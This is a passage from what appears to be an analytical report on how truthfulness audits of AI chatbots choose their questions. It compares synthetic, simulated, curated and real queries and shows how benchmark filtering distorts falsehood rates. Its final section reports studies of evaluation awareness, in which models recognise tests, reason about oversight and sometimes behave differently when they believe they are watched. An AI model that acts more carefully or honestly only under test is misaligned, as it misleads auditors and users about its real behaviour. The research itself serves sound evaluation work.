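| Right page in the top five, same five pages every time | 0.233 | 0.545 |

The rows about pages and search cover only the 165 authentic questions that a page could answer. The last row is a trivial strategy that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages. On authentic queries it did as well as the best of the three search methods, because students often asked about the same few things. The academic calendar alone answered a quarter of the questions.

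The synthetic questions also favoured the wrong search method. A hybrid method that added keyword matching scored highest on them, but on the authentic questions it scored slightly lower than the same system without keyword matching, and it took 1.7 times as long.

The 322 questions came from only 89 students, who may have written more briefly in a survey than they would to a chatbot. Kucia and Gawlik also used the generator's default settings, and instructions to write short questions about common tasks would presumably have narrowed the gap. But they wouldn't have produced questions like the 49% of students' questions that no single page answered. Some of these needed live data or personal details, and others were too vague. To handle them truthfully, a chatbot has to look something up, ask what the student means or admit that it can't answer.

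Questions written from a document leave out those that no document answers, because the generator starts with a page that contains the answer. Some test builders narrow the set further. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) describes a benchmark called ARES that keeps a question only if a search for it finds the page it came from.

This hides the falsehoods a model makes up when it has no answer. Suppose a chatbot answers 3% of answerable questions falsely and invents answers to 20% of unanswerable ones. With the faculty's mix of questions, the real falsehood rate would be 11.3%, but a synthetic test would measure 3%. The gap would probably be smaller for a general chatbot with web search, which would face fewer unanswerable questions than the faculty's chatbot.

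Synthetic questions can also contain part of the answer. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) had people and models write queries from the same descriptions of someone who needs information. For a person worried after a trip to Britain during the mad cow outbreak, a typical human query would be "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", using terms that the searcher would learn only from the results.

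Software flagged 7.4% of the models' meaningful terms as showing knowledge of this kind, and the flagged terms occurred in 97 of 100 topics. People who checked a sample agreed with about two-thirds of the flags. Telling the models to avoid such terms reduced their use but didn't eliminate it. Choosing among the finished queries removed 99% of the flagged terms. A truthfulness auditor should also select queries this way, since a question that already names the right disease is easier to answer correctly.

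van Elburg and colleagues tested how well synthetic questions compare retrieval systems. On four collections, each with about 100 human and 100 synthetic questions, the systems consistently did worse on the human ones. The two kinds of question ranked different search settings in a similar order, but they often disagreed about which language model was best, and sometimes reversed the order. One possible cause is that GPT-4o's style of writing questions and reference answers favoured some models. Certifiers who compare several companies' models would face this second, less reliable kind of comparison.

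### Simulated users and real users

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (May 2026), Mehri, Laban and colleagues compared 24 user simulators with real WildChat users. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and started a simulated conversation from a summary of each user's goal. Another model then described each real or simulated user's behavior, including how they made requests, gave background, reacted to answers and expressed themselves.

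The researchers embedded these descriptions and grouped them into 500 clusters. They then used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how real and simulated users were spread across the clusters. As a baseline, they compared the real users with other WildChat users who had similar goals.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
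| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, a simulator trained on WildChat | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| GPT-5.4 and UserLM-8b combined | 0.257 | 0.401 |

Even the closest simulator was about nine times as far from real users as real users were from each other on coding, and about 20 times as far on writing. A simple classifier told real from simulated behaviour 91% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulator. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to reproduce users' terse, businesslike orders and added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users rarely showed.

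Mehri and colleagues propose fixing this by combining simulators that behave differently, choosing one at random for each conversation. This helped a little. On coding, the best combination lowered the divergence from 0.246 to 0.226, which is still eight times the baseline. Combining two similar simulators didn't help.

Part of the measured gap may come from the assistants rather than the simulators. The real users talked to older OpenAI models, while the simulated users talked to a newer Qwen model, which may have given them less to complain about. The study also covers coding and writing, not factual questions, so it doesn't show how much the gap would change a falsehood rate.

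For *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,124 conversations in which people planned trips, meals, gifts or courses of study with a chatbot, and 1,856 in which a language model played the user. People wrote an average of 37 tokens (words or parts of words) per message, while simulated users wrote 178. People were polite in 4.7% of conversations, and simulated users in 99.8%.

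Annotators found significantly more false or invented content in the human conversations than in the simulated ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to people's requests for specific things, such as a weather forecast or a link to a course, which the chatbots often couldn't supply. But the comparison is confounded because people judged their own conversations while outside annotators judged the simulated ones, and because the people talked to a wider range of chatbots.

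The human questions here were mostly more specific than the synthetic ones, but van Elburg and colleagues found the reverse in three of their four collections. The results probably differ because a generator given a document can produce questions about any detail in it, while a simulator given only a task description has few details to draw on.

Simulated users can also get different results from the same assistant. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o handle customers' requests to a shop. Its success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. They then gave people 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks where simulated customers never succeeded to tasks where they always did.

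Simulated success on these tasks averaged 50% by design, and Americans succeeded 45.2% of the time, but the gap within each level of simulated success averaged 15.1 points. People succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks where simulated customers always failed, and on 39.0% of those where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time. Some of the first gap would appear even if the simulations were simply repeated, because a task that fails five times out of five has often done so partly by chance. The average gap was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7), so simulated users represent some groups worse than others.

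When a simulator is trained on real conversations, the audit's result depends on which conversations the developer chose. Suh and Chang trained simulators on seven public corpora and used each one to put the same 100 school maths problems to two assistants. With the WildChat simulator, Qwen2.5-14B solved 9.6% and Llama-3.1-8B solved 10.0%. With the ShareGPT simulator, they solved 24.8% and 14.4% respectively. A certifier could therefore report a tie or a clear winner depending on the corpus. Running the audit with several simulators would at least reveal this dependence, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also recommends evaluating across simulators.

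Simulators have been more useful for choosing what to test next. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of a customer service agent at the bank Nubank. Simulated and real failure scores were highly correlated across versions, although four versions are very few for a correlation. Nubank uses the simulator to choose which changes to test in a live trial with customers, then uses the trial to measure their effect. A certifier could likewise use simulated users to look for kinds of falsehood, then measure how common they are on real queries.

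### Four tests of fidelity

A certifier can check a synthetic set in four ways, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the certifier compares | What it needs from real use |
|---|---|---|
| Surface statistics | Length, typing errors, messages per conversation | Averages |
| Topic shares | The mix of subjects and tasks | A usage summary |
| Real-or-synthetic classifier | Whether software can tell the two sets apart | Real queries, which can stay inside the developer's systems |
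| Falsehood rates | The audited model's errors on both sets | Judged answers to a random sample of real queries |

Synthetic queries can easily imitate the surface statistics of real ones and still give different results. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared 1,000 real searches of the Danish National Encyclopedia with synthetic ones, including a set that a model had rewritten as short keyword phrases, the form that real queries typically take. It then tested a method in which a language model drafts a hypothetical answer and the search uses that draft. Compared with an ordinary search, this method raised the share of searches that found any source by 14.2 percentage points on the real queries and 32.9 points on the synthetic keyword queries.

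The paper's main comparison shows an even larger gap, with over 90% of synthetic queries needing a language model's help compared with 27.8% of real ones. This seems to overstate the difference, because ordinary search found sources for about 60% of the synthetic keyword phrases, leaving about 40% that needed help.

Two query sets can still differ when their topic shares match. Suh and Chang could tell public corpora apart even after matching them on topic and task. Checking whether a classifier can tell two sets apart is a stricter test, and people can attempt it too. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) showed three people sets of three political prompts: a real one, one made by filling in a template, and one that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing 20 real examples on the topic. They ranked the real and model-written prompts as almost equally likely to come from a person,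 with average ranks of 1.25 and 1.26, and the templated ones as less likely, at 1.53.

Templated and model-written prompts also gave different estimates of the same model's political leaning. Chalkidis had too few real prompts to estimate the leaning from them, so the study can't show whether the more realistic synthetic prompts gave the more accurate estimate.

A synthetic set can pass the first three tests and still give the wrong falsehood rate, because a small group of missing questions can account for most of the falsehoods. Suppose 5% of real queries ask for something the model can't find out, and it invents an answer to 60% of them. It answers 2% of all other queries falsely, so its real falsehood rate is 4.9%. A synthetic set that lacks the first group but otherwise matches real queries would give a rate of 2%.

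Average length would hardly differ between these two sets, and no topic's share could differ by more than 5 percentage points. Even the best possible classifier would identify a query's source correctly only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most certifiers would pass the synthetic set, even though it would miss more than half of the falsehoods. Failing the classifier test isn't conclusive either, since the sets may differ only in greetings and thanks.

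The fourth test measures the quantity on the certificate, but it needs a fairly large sample. Suppose a model gives false answers to 5% of a large synthetic set and to 10 of 200 random real queries, which is also 5%. The second figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true rate for real queries could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. *HALLMARK* (2026), which compares synthetic and real examples of invented citations, also notes that finding no difference in a small sample may only mean there was too little data to detect one.

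To show that the synthetic and real rates agree to within a percentage point, the certifier would need as many real queries as it takes to measure the real rate directly. The comparison is still useful if the developer is willing to score real queries once but the certifier wants a set it can keep, publish and reuse. Since synthetic queries can change the ranking of models, the certifier would have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

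Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 authentic queries before launching a system. At a 5% falsehood rate, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is too wide to certify the rate. But if half of users' questions had no answer in the documents, a sample of that size would easily show it.

### Where synthetic queries are the better choice

Questions written from public documents reveal nothing about users, so anyone can inspect them and repeat the audit. Paraphrases of real conversations, and simulators trained on them, can reproduce details from those conversations. A privacy-preserving generator limits this risk but loses some unusual questions.

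Synthetic queries can also cover topics that are rare in the available logs. Chalkidis found 1,313 real prompts on six political topics, but only four concerned the conflict between Iran and the US and Israel, because the logs predated it. A generator can write hundreds of questions about this morning's news, which the audited model can't have seen in training. But if it writes them from news articles, it will again leave out the questions that no article answers yet.

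An imperfect set of synthetic questions about a rare topic has little effect on the overall falsehood rate. If questions about medicine doses make up 1% of use, and synthetic ones overstate the falsehood rate by 10 percentage points, the overall rate rises by 0.1 points. The same error on a topic that makes up 40% of use would add 4 points. A certifier should therefore use its limited real queries for common topics and synthetic ones for rare or very recent topics. It should also report the synthetic results separately, since a 10-point error matters a great deal to someone asking about a dose.

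## Expert-written and adversarially filtered questions

A certifier can also take questions from a curated set, such as SimpleQA. These sets usually have carefully checked answers, and anyone can put the same questions to several companies' models. But the people who build these sets tend to look for questions that models get wrong, so the falsehood rate on a curated set can be many times the rate in real use.

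### From real searches to hard questions

Natural Questions, which Google researchers published in 2019, contains real queries to Google's search engine. The researchers took queries of at least eight words that several people had entered within a short time, and annotators looked for answers on Wikipedia. Nobody removed questions that models could already answer, so the set is closer to real use than most later ones. But it leaves out shorter queries and questions that only one person asked.

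TruthfulQA (2021), by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. The researchers tried their first questions on GPT-3 and dropped most of those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on a model. The best model in their study answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. This gap is evidence that models repeat misconceptions, but presumably few of the questions GPT-3's users asked were about them.

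For SimpleQA (2024), OpenAI had people write short questions with one indisputable answer. The writers saw several answers to each question from OpenAI's models of the time, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a different question if none of them was wrong. A second person then answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if the two people agreed. The roughly 4,000 questions stayed hard for later models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that two versions of GPT-5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, answered 49% and 52% of them incorrectly.

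### How Google built FACTS Parametric

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests of factual accuracy that Google released in December 2025. One of them, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory. The researchers started with questions that interested many people, then narrowed them down.

| Step | Likely effect on the set |
|---|---|
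| Take the least frequent of the eligible topics | Harder |
| Keep questions with one short, stable answer | Easier to judge, but no advice, explanations or news |
| Keep questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with support from Wikipedia, using search | No unanswerable questions |
| Keep questions that five other models all got wrong without search | Much harder |
| Have three people check each question and answer | Fewer wrong reference answers |

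Many of the questions still look like real searches, such as "kevin abstract hometown". But they are unusually difficult, because the researchers found that strictly following user interest produced popular, easy topics.

The benchmark ranks models by the share of questions they answer correctly, and this ranking can differ greatly from a ranking by falsehoods. The last column of the table shows what remains after subtracting correct answers and non-answers.

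| Model | Correct | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 1% | 22% |
| o3 | 57% | 2% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 13% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 68% | 16% |

GPT-5 mini gave the second-fewest correct answers of 15 models, but also the fewest wrong ones. A truthfulness audit that ranked models by wrong answers as a share of all questions would put it first.

Developers also report results on newer sets. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, another entry in the online index to Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection from SimpleQA. It also reports that on ECLeKTic, which draws on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, 12.1% of the model's answers were wrong and 55.2% were "unsure". Few users would tolerate a chatbot that was unsure more than half the time, so the result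 presumably reflects the choice of obscure questions.

### What filtering does to a score

Suppose 1,000 questions are a random sample of real use, and model A answers 100 of them falsely. A benchmark builder keeps those 100 and discards the rest. Model B also answers 100 of the original questions falsely, including 40 of the 100 that A got wrong. On the filtered set, A's falsehood rate is 100% and B's is 40%, although both rates are 10% in real use.

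In general, B's rate on the filtered set is

P(B wrong | A wrong) = P(both wrong) / P(A wrong),

which here is 4% / 10% = 40%. If the two models' errors were independent, B would score 10%, its real rate. If they made exactly the same errors, B would score 100%. The score therefore depends on how many errors B shares with A as well as on how many it makes.

This error occurs within each topic, so reweighting by topic can't correct it. The builder could recover B's real error rate by also testing it on the 900 discarded questions, of which B gets 60 wrong (6.7%). Weighting the kept and discarded questions by their shares of the original set gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 6.7% = 10%. A random sample of the discarded questions would be enough, but only if the original 1,000 represented real use.

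Filtering also increases the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose ten of the 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and A gave the true answer to those ten questions. The builder marks A wrong on all ten and keeps them. Wrong reference answers then make up 10% of the filtered set instead of 1%, and even a perfect model would appear to have a falsehood rate of 10%. This is a good reason to have people check the questions after filtering, as Cheng and colleagues did.

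Mistakes in grading can have a similar effect. On OpenAI's difficult prompts about hate, 86.8% of GPT-5.5's answers were graded acceptable, compared with 94.3% of GPT-5.4's. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

### How the choice of filter can change the ranking

Model C answers 120 of the original 1,000 questions falsely, so it is slightly worse than B. A second builder filters the same questions with model D, which also gets 100 wrong.

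| Model | Falsehood rate on all 1,000 questions | On the 100 that A got wrong | On the 100 that D got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| C | 12% | 30% | 60% |

C looks better than B on the first filtered set and far worse on the second. This could happen if C and D came from the same company and had similar training data.

Cheng and colleagues filtered FACTS Parametric with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that the filtering would not favour or penalise any of the commercial models they planned to compare. For FACTS Search, a second test in which models can search the web, they filtered with Google's Gemini models instead. They removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search and, for some parts of the test, also removed questions that a Gemini model could answer with search.

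Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second of 15 models on FACTS Parametric but 13th on FACTS Search. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked ninth on Parametric and last on Search. The Gemini filters may have contributed to these lower rankings on Search, but the two tests also measure different skills, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both.

The overall FACTS score gives equal weight to four tests, which also cover questions about images and supplied documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 62.1 overall and GPT-5 scores 61.8. If FACTS Search counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, GPT-5 would lead 65.0 to 62.4. To choose between these weights, a certifier would need to know how people use the products.

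Despite these problems, a large gap between two models on a filtered set is usually informative. A model that does much better than another on several sets with different filters is probably more accurate in general. Filtered sets are less reliable for comparing models with similar scores, or when one of the models is related to the model used for filtering.

### Difficult prompts compared with representative ones

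In June 2026, Williams and colleagues compared difficult and representative prompts directly, although for disallowed content rather than truthfulness. Both kinds came from real ChatGPT conversations, and the difficult ones were those on which earlier models had misbehaved. They tested which kind better predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common with the next model. They had results for nine categories, such as harassment and extremism, across three releases.

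In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The representative prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Williams and colleagues give no p-value for this comparison, but we can roughly estimate one from the published results. Only the representative prompts were right in five cases, and only the difficult prompts were right in none. A two-sided exact test on those five cases gives p = 0.06. Even this may overstate the evidence, because the same models and categories appear in several cases.

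Three of the five cases concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the difficult extremism prompts, so these prompts predicted no change and were counted as wrong in all three cases. Without those cases, the representative prompts were right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult ones in 7 of 10. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the representative prompts were right in 20 and the difficult ones in 16. The representative prompts did better, but the evidence is weaker than the accuracy rates of 92% and 54% suggest.

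The study does report p = 0.047 for a different test, which measured how well each method forecast GPT-5.4's actual rates in the nine categories. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse. The correction raised the p-value to that level from 0.006, and they don't consider the result confirmatory.

The forecasts show how an auditor might convert a score on hard questions into a rate for real use. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, relating three earlier models' scores on the difficult prompts to their production rates. They then used the line to forecast GPT-5.4's production rate from its score.

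This worked well for violence, where the forecast was 12.1 cases per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 13.7. It failed for non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the difficult prompts. The forecast there was 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. To try this with factual errors, a certifier would need both figures for several earlier models, and three points are very few for fitting a line.

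### What a percentage reduction means

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model from May to August 2026, reduced false claims by 52.5% on high-stakes prompts and by 37.3% on conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also charts the rates behind such comparisons and describes the prompts as showing where the model is most likely to hallucinate.

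Reductions of this size are good evidence that the new model handles such prompts better than GPT-5.3 Instant did, but errors in ordinary use may not have fallen by a similar percentage. The study of disallowed content shows how far changes on difficult prompts can differ from changes in ordinary use. The table compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1 in the eight categories where the difficult prompts produced any unsafe answers.

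| Category | Change on difficult prompts | Change in production |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | −90% | −23% |
| Hate | −87% | −53% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | −53% | −44% |
| Violent wrongdoing | −49% | +26% |
| Sexual content | −41% | +67% |
| Violence | −37% | +1% |
| Harassment | −35% | −20% |
| Self-harm | −35% | −9% |

GPT-5.2 improved on the difficult prompts in every category, but its production rate fell in only five, and always by a smaller percentage. At the previous release, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on the difficult prompts in all eight categories, while its production rate rose in four and fell in four. Some of the production changes, such as the one for self-harm, are small enough to be due to chance.

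When a test set is made up of questions a model got wrong, the model can appear to improve on a retest even if it hasn't changed. Suppose model A answers 1,000 questions. It always gets 60 of them wrong and gets each of another 80 wrong half the time, so it makes about 100 errors, and users flag them all. If A answers the flagged questions again, it will get only about 80 wrong, which looks like a 20% reduction in errors.

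OpenAI avoids this mistake if both models write new answers to the flagged conversations. But model B, which is as accurate as A overall, would get only 40 of the 100 wrong. It would appear to have halved the error rate because the questions came from A's failures. The effect is smaller if the flagged conversations come from many models.

Flagged conversations also include only errors that users noticed. If a model stopped making obvious mistakes, such as naming the wrong president, it would repeat a smaller share of the flagged errors, even if it invented as many plausible statistics as before.

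De-identification may affect the comparison too. In a separate test on representative prompts, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that de-identification caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other. The flagged conversations are also de-identified, so the same problem could make an improvement on them look larger or smaller than it is.

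The announcement's figure of 52.5% "fewer hallucinated claims" could refer to the number of hallucinated claims or to their share of all claims. If it referred to the number, and the new model made 20% fewer claims overall, the share would have fallen by only 41%. OpenAI probably meant the share, since that is what the system card measures.

Even a large improvement on high-stakes prompts may hardly change the overall falsehood rate. If such prompts make up 2% of use, and the falsehood rate on them falls from 20% to 9.5%, the overall rate falls by only about 0.2 percentage points.

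The size of an improvement can also depend on the settings. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations was largest when the models answered very quickly and with little reasoning. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but according to a note under the results, scores are the maximum at any level of effort. For a hallucination rate, this presumably means the lowest, so people who use other settings may see more errors.

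### When curated questions are the better choice

Random samples usually miss very rare failures, but an expert who suspects that a model confuses two drugs with similar names can test this with a few dozen questions. The result won't show how often users ask about those drugs, but the developer can fix the problem without knowing that.

Short questions with known answers are also easier to judge. The judge for FACTS Parametric only compares a name or number with the reference answer, whereas a judge of long responses has to find and check each claim. Even so, Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade every answer three times and averaged the grades. They also checked that a panel of models from three companies would produce the same ranking, which matters when the judge is one of the ranked models.

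Writing and marking questions on expert topics requires knowledge that most people lack. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that people without medical training can't reliably tell whether health advice is sound. They interviewed experts, turned their reasoning into written standards, and built automated judges that apply them. Their tests covered the neutrality and source quality of AI news reports, so they don't show that the method works for medical facts.

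Hard questions can also let an auditor distinguish models by checking fewer answers. An auditor needs about 2,300 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between falsehood rates of 1% and 2%. If a harder set raises the rates to 20% and 40%, about 80 questions per model are enough. In OpenAI's health tests, which score the quality of answers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 95.5 on one version of HealthBench, but Astra led by 36.6 to 33.1 on the Hard version.

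Finally, a fixed set lets an auditor test every company's models under the same conditions. All models in FACTS Search use the same search engine, so none gains from having a better one. This makes the comparison fairer but less like real use, because a person using ChatGPT or Gemini gets that product's own search tool.

### A representative core and a curated supplement

An audit can include both difficult and representative questions if it reports them separately. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 does this for disallowed content. On difficult prompts, 17.8% of the model's answers broke the harassment policy. On representative conversations, the estimate was 0.056%, about 320 times lower. Both figures are useful, but only the second describes ordinary use. For factual errors as a whole, the card gives results only for flagged conversations, so it lacks an estimate for representative conversations.

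A truthfulness audit with both parts might look like this:

| Part | Questions | False answers | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 2,000 random real queries | 100 (5%) | The product's overall falsehood rate |
| Extra real queries | 500 random real questions about medicine doses | 40 (8%) | The falsehood rate for people asking about doses |
| Expert questions | 300 written questions about dangerous drug combinations | 90 (30%) | The model's performance on this set |

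Pooling all 2,800 questions would give a falsehood rate of 8.2%, but that rate would not describe any group of users. The certifier could raise it just by adding more expert questions.

The dose questions can count toward the overall rate, weighted by their share of traffic. The expert questions have no such weight because they weren't drawn from real traffic, so auditors should report their result alongside the overall rate without including it in the calculation.

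The certificate can set a separate limit for each part, so that a model with a dangerous weakness can't pass on a good average. For example, it could require an overall falsehood rate below 5% and no more than three false answers to the 300 expert questions. The model in the table would fail the second limit however well it did on ordinary queries.

Goldfarb and colleagues combine real, expert-written and synthetic prompts in one test set. They aim to keep about 65% of it fixed, so that results are comparable over time, and replace the rest as the subject changes. They lock the fixed part before each round and don't publish it, because developers could train their models on the questions. A certifier could apply these rules to the supplement but would need to redraw the core from recent traffic, since a core that stays 65% fixed would gradually stop resembling what people ask.

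FACTS Parametric has a public and a private half of 1,052 questions each, so an auditor can check whether a model was trained on the public questions. If the model's accuracy is more than about 4 points higher on the public half than on the private half, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The certifier could split the expert supplement the same way and publish one half so that outsiders can judge whether the questions are fair.

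## Whether the model can tell audit queries from real ones

An audit's questions can match real use in topic and difficulty and still look like a test. "In what year did the Suez Canal open? Answer with the year only" has the same answer as "hey when did the suez canal open, arguing with my dad", but only the first resembles an exam question. If a model answers exam-like questions more carefully, the audit will measure answers that are more careful than the ones users get.

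Evaluation awareness means that a model can tell, or says it believes, that it is being tested. Researchers measure whether a model can identify a test when asked, whether it mentions being tested without prompting, and whether it behaves differently because it recognises a test. Only a change in behaviour biases the falsehood rate, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. A model might correctly identify an exam question as a test when asked, yet answer the question without considering whether it is being tested.

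### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.2

In their replay study, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work in a fresh session and asked whether each came from ordinary use or a test. They also searched the model's original reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and for reasoning about oversight, such as how someone might grade the answer.

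| Material | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| AIME, a maths competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, a private question set | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
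| Tests for scheming against users or developers | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |

GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, but it labelled replayed traffic that way no more often than real traffic. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments, which can look exactly like exam questions.

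The exam-style sets are the closest to a factual test such as SimpleQA. GPT-5.2 almost always identified them when asked, but reasoned about oversight in only about one answer in 100. The zero counts for mentions of alignment tests are less informative, because a remark such as "this is a competition problem" wouldn't necessarily count as mentioning an alignment test.

The labels probably overstate what the model recognises as it answers, because GPT-5.2 judged finished transcripts that included the reply, and the question mentioned that some were tests. The experiment replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations with users, whereas an audit before release puts a new model into its predecessor's conversations, which may look less natural to it.

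### Measurements on other models

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models similar questions about 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three large companies did best. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents.

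On this scale, GPT-5.2's labels for AIME and real traffic score about 0.97. The transcripts probably explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues took their real transcripts from public sources, and many were coding sessions, which are harder to tell from coding tests than casual chats are from maths competition problems.

Smaller open models do worse. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Kumar and colleagues tested 37 of them on chat transcripts, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Some of this apparent awareness was only sensitivity to format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) had separated format from awareness by rewriting real ShareGPT queries as exam items and adding test prompts in a conversational style. When Nayan and colleagues used that set, the best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676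 to 0.508, which is close to guessing.

This correction is important for research on what models represent about their situation, but it matters less for a truthfulness audit. If exam formatting makes a model's answers more careful, the measured falsehood rate is wrong whether the model inferred the question's purpose or only reacted to the layout.

If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't detected the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of detection in the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) of six open models. In every model, at least one layer separated WildChat prompts from prompts in MASK, a test of honesty, with a score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on MASK showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal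 signal hardly predicted which outputs did. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the scores, but an auditor who only searched the answers for phrases like "this is a test" would still miss a great deal.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model could distinguish fully synthetic scenarios from real coding sessions. Scenarios built from real sessions were harder to distinguish, and on some measures the model couldn't tell them from the originals. In Anthropic's automated behavioural tests, it mentioned that it might be being tested in about 6% of transcripts, generally in the most extreme scenarios.

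### Effects on truthfulness

A model that recognises a test could state fewer falsehoods because it hedges, declines to answer or checks its work more often. It could also state more if it guesses when it would have told a real user that it didn't know. No published experiment seems to have measured a frontier model's falsehood rate on the same factual questions with and without signs of a test.

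The closest evidence comes from *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025), which tested one small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the same tasks in test-like and everyday wording. On arithmetic, the test-like wording lengthened the model's reasoning by about 300 to 360 characters and raised accuracy by 2 percentage points at medium reasoning effort and 12 at high effort. Each condition had 50 runs, so those gains are one and six extra correct answers.

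In another comparison, the model was told either that someone would review its reasoning or that it should give only a brief final answer. At each level of effort, it made two confident errors when told of the review and four when told to be brief, in 24 runs per condition. Praising caution instead of confidence also reduced confident errors from eight to four and increased hedging. These results all point towards fewer falsehoods under observation, but the counts are very small. The prompts also differed in what they asked the model to do, and a model that has to show its steps may do better on arithmetic whether or not it recognises a test.

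The instructions matter even more in the citation task. The test-like version required exactly three references, while the everyday version let the model say it was uncertain. The model gave no references in nearly 75% of its answers to the everyday version. Permission to abstain probably explains this better than any belief about being tested.

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, found larger effects in the opposite direction. They rewrote 371 role-play prompts to look more like real use and tested six models. On average, honest answers rose by 12.6 percentage points, deceptive answers fell by 25.5 and refusals rose by 12.8. At face value, tests make models look less honest than they are.

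However, the rewriting seems to have changed the task. One original prompt has the model play an employee who wants to spread rumours about a colleague, and write the employee's next line. In the rewritten version, a user who wants the colleague's promotion asks for advice on spreading the rumours. A model can write a deceitful character's dialogue without deceiving anyone, so a drop in "deception" between these two prompts is weak evidence about factual accuracy.

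Studies of refusals show that the effect of a test is hard to isolate. Nayan and colleagues added a line to harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. Compliance was 18.0% without an added line, 13.2% with a line stating that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% with one stating that the situation was real. Since both lines had nearly the same effect, the models may have been reacting to any hint that the answer had consequences.

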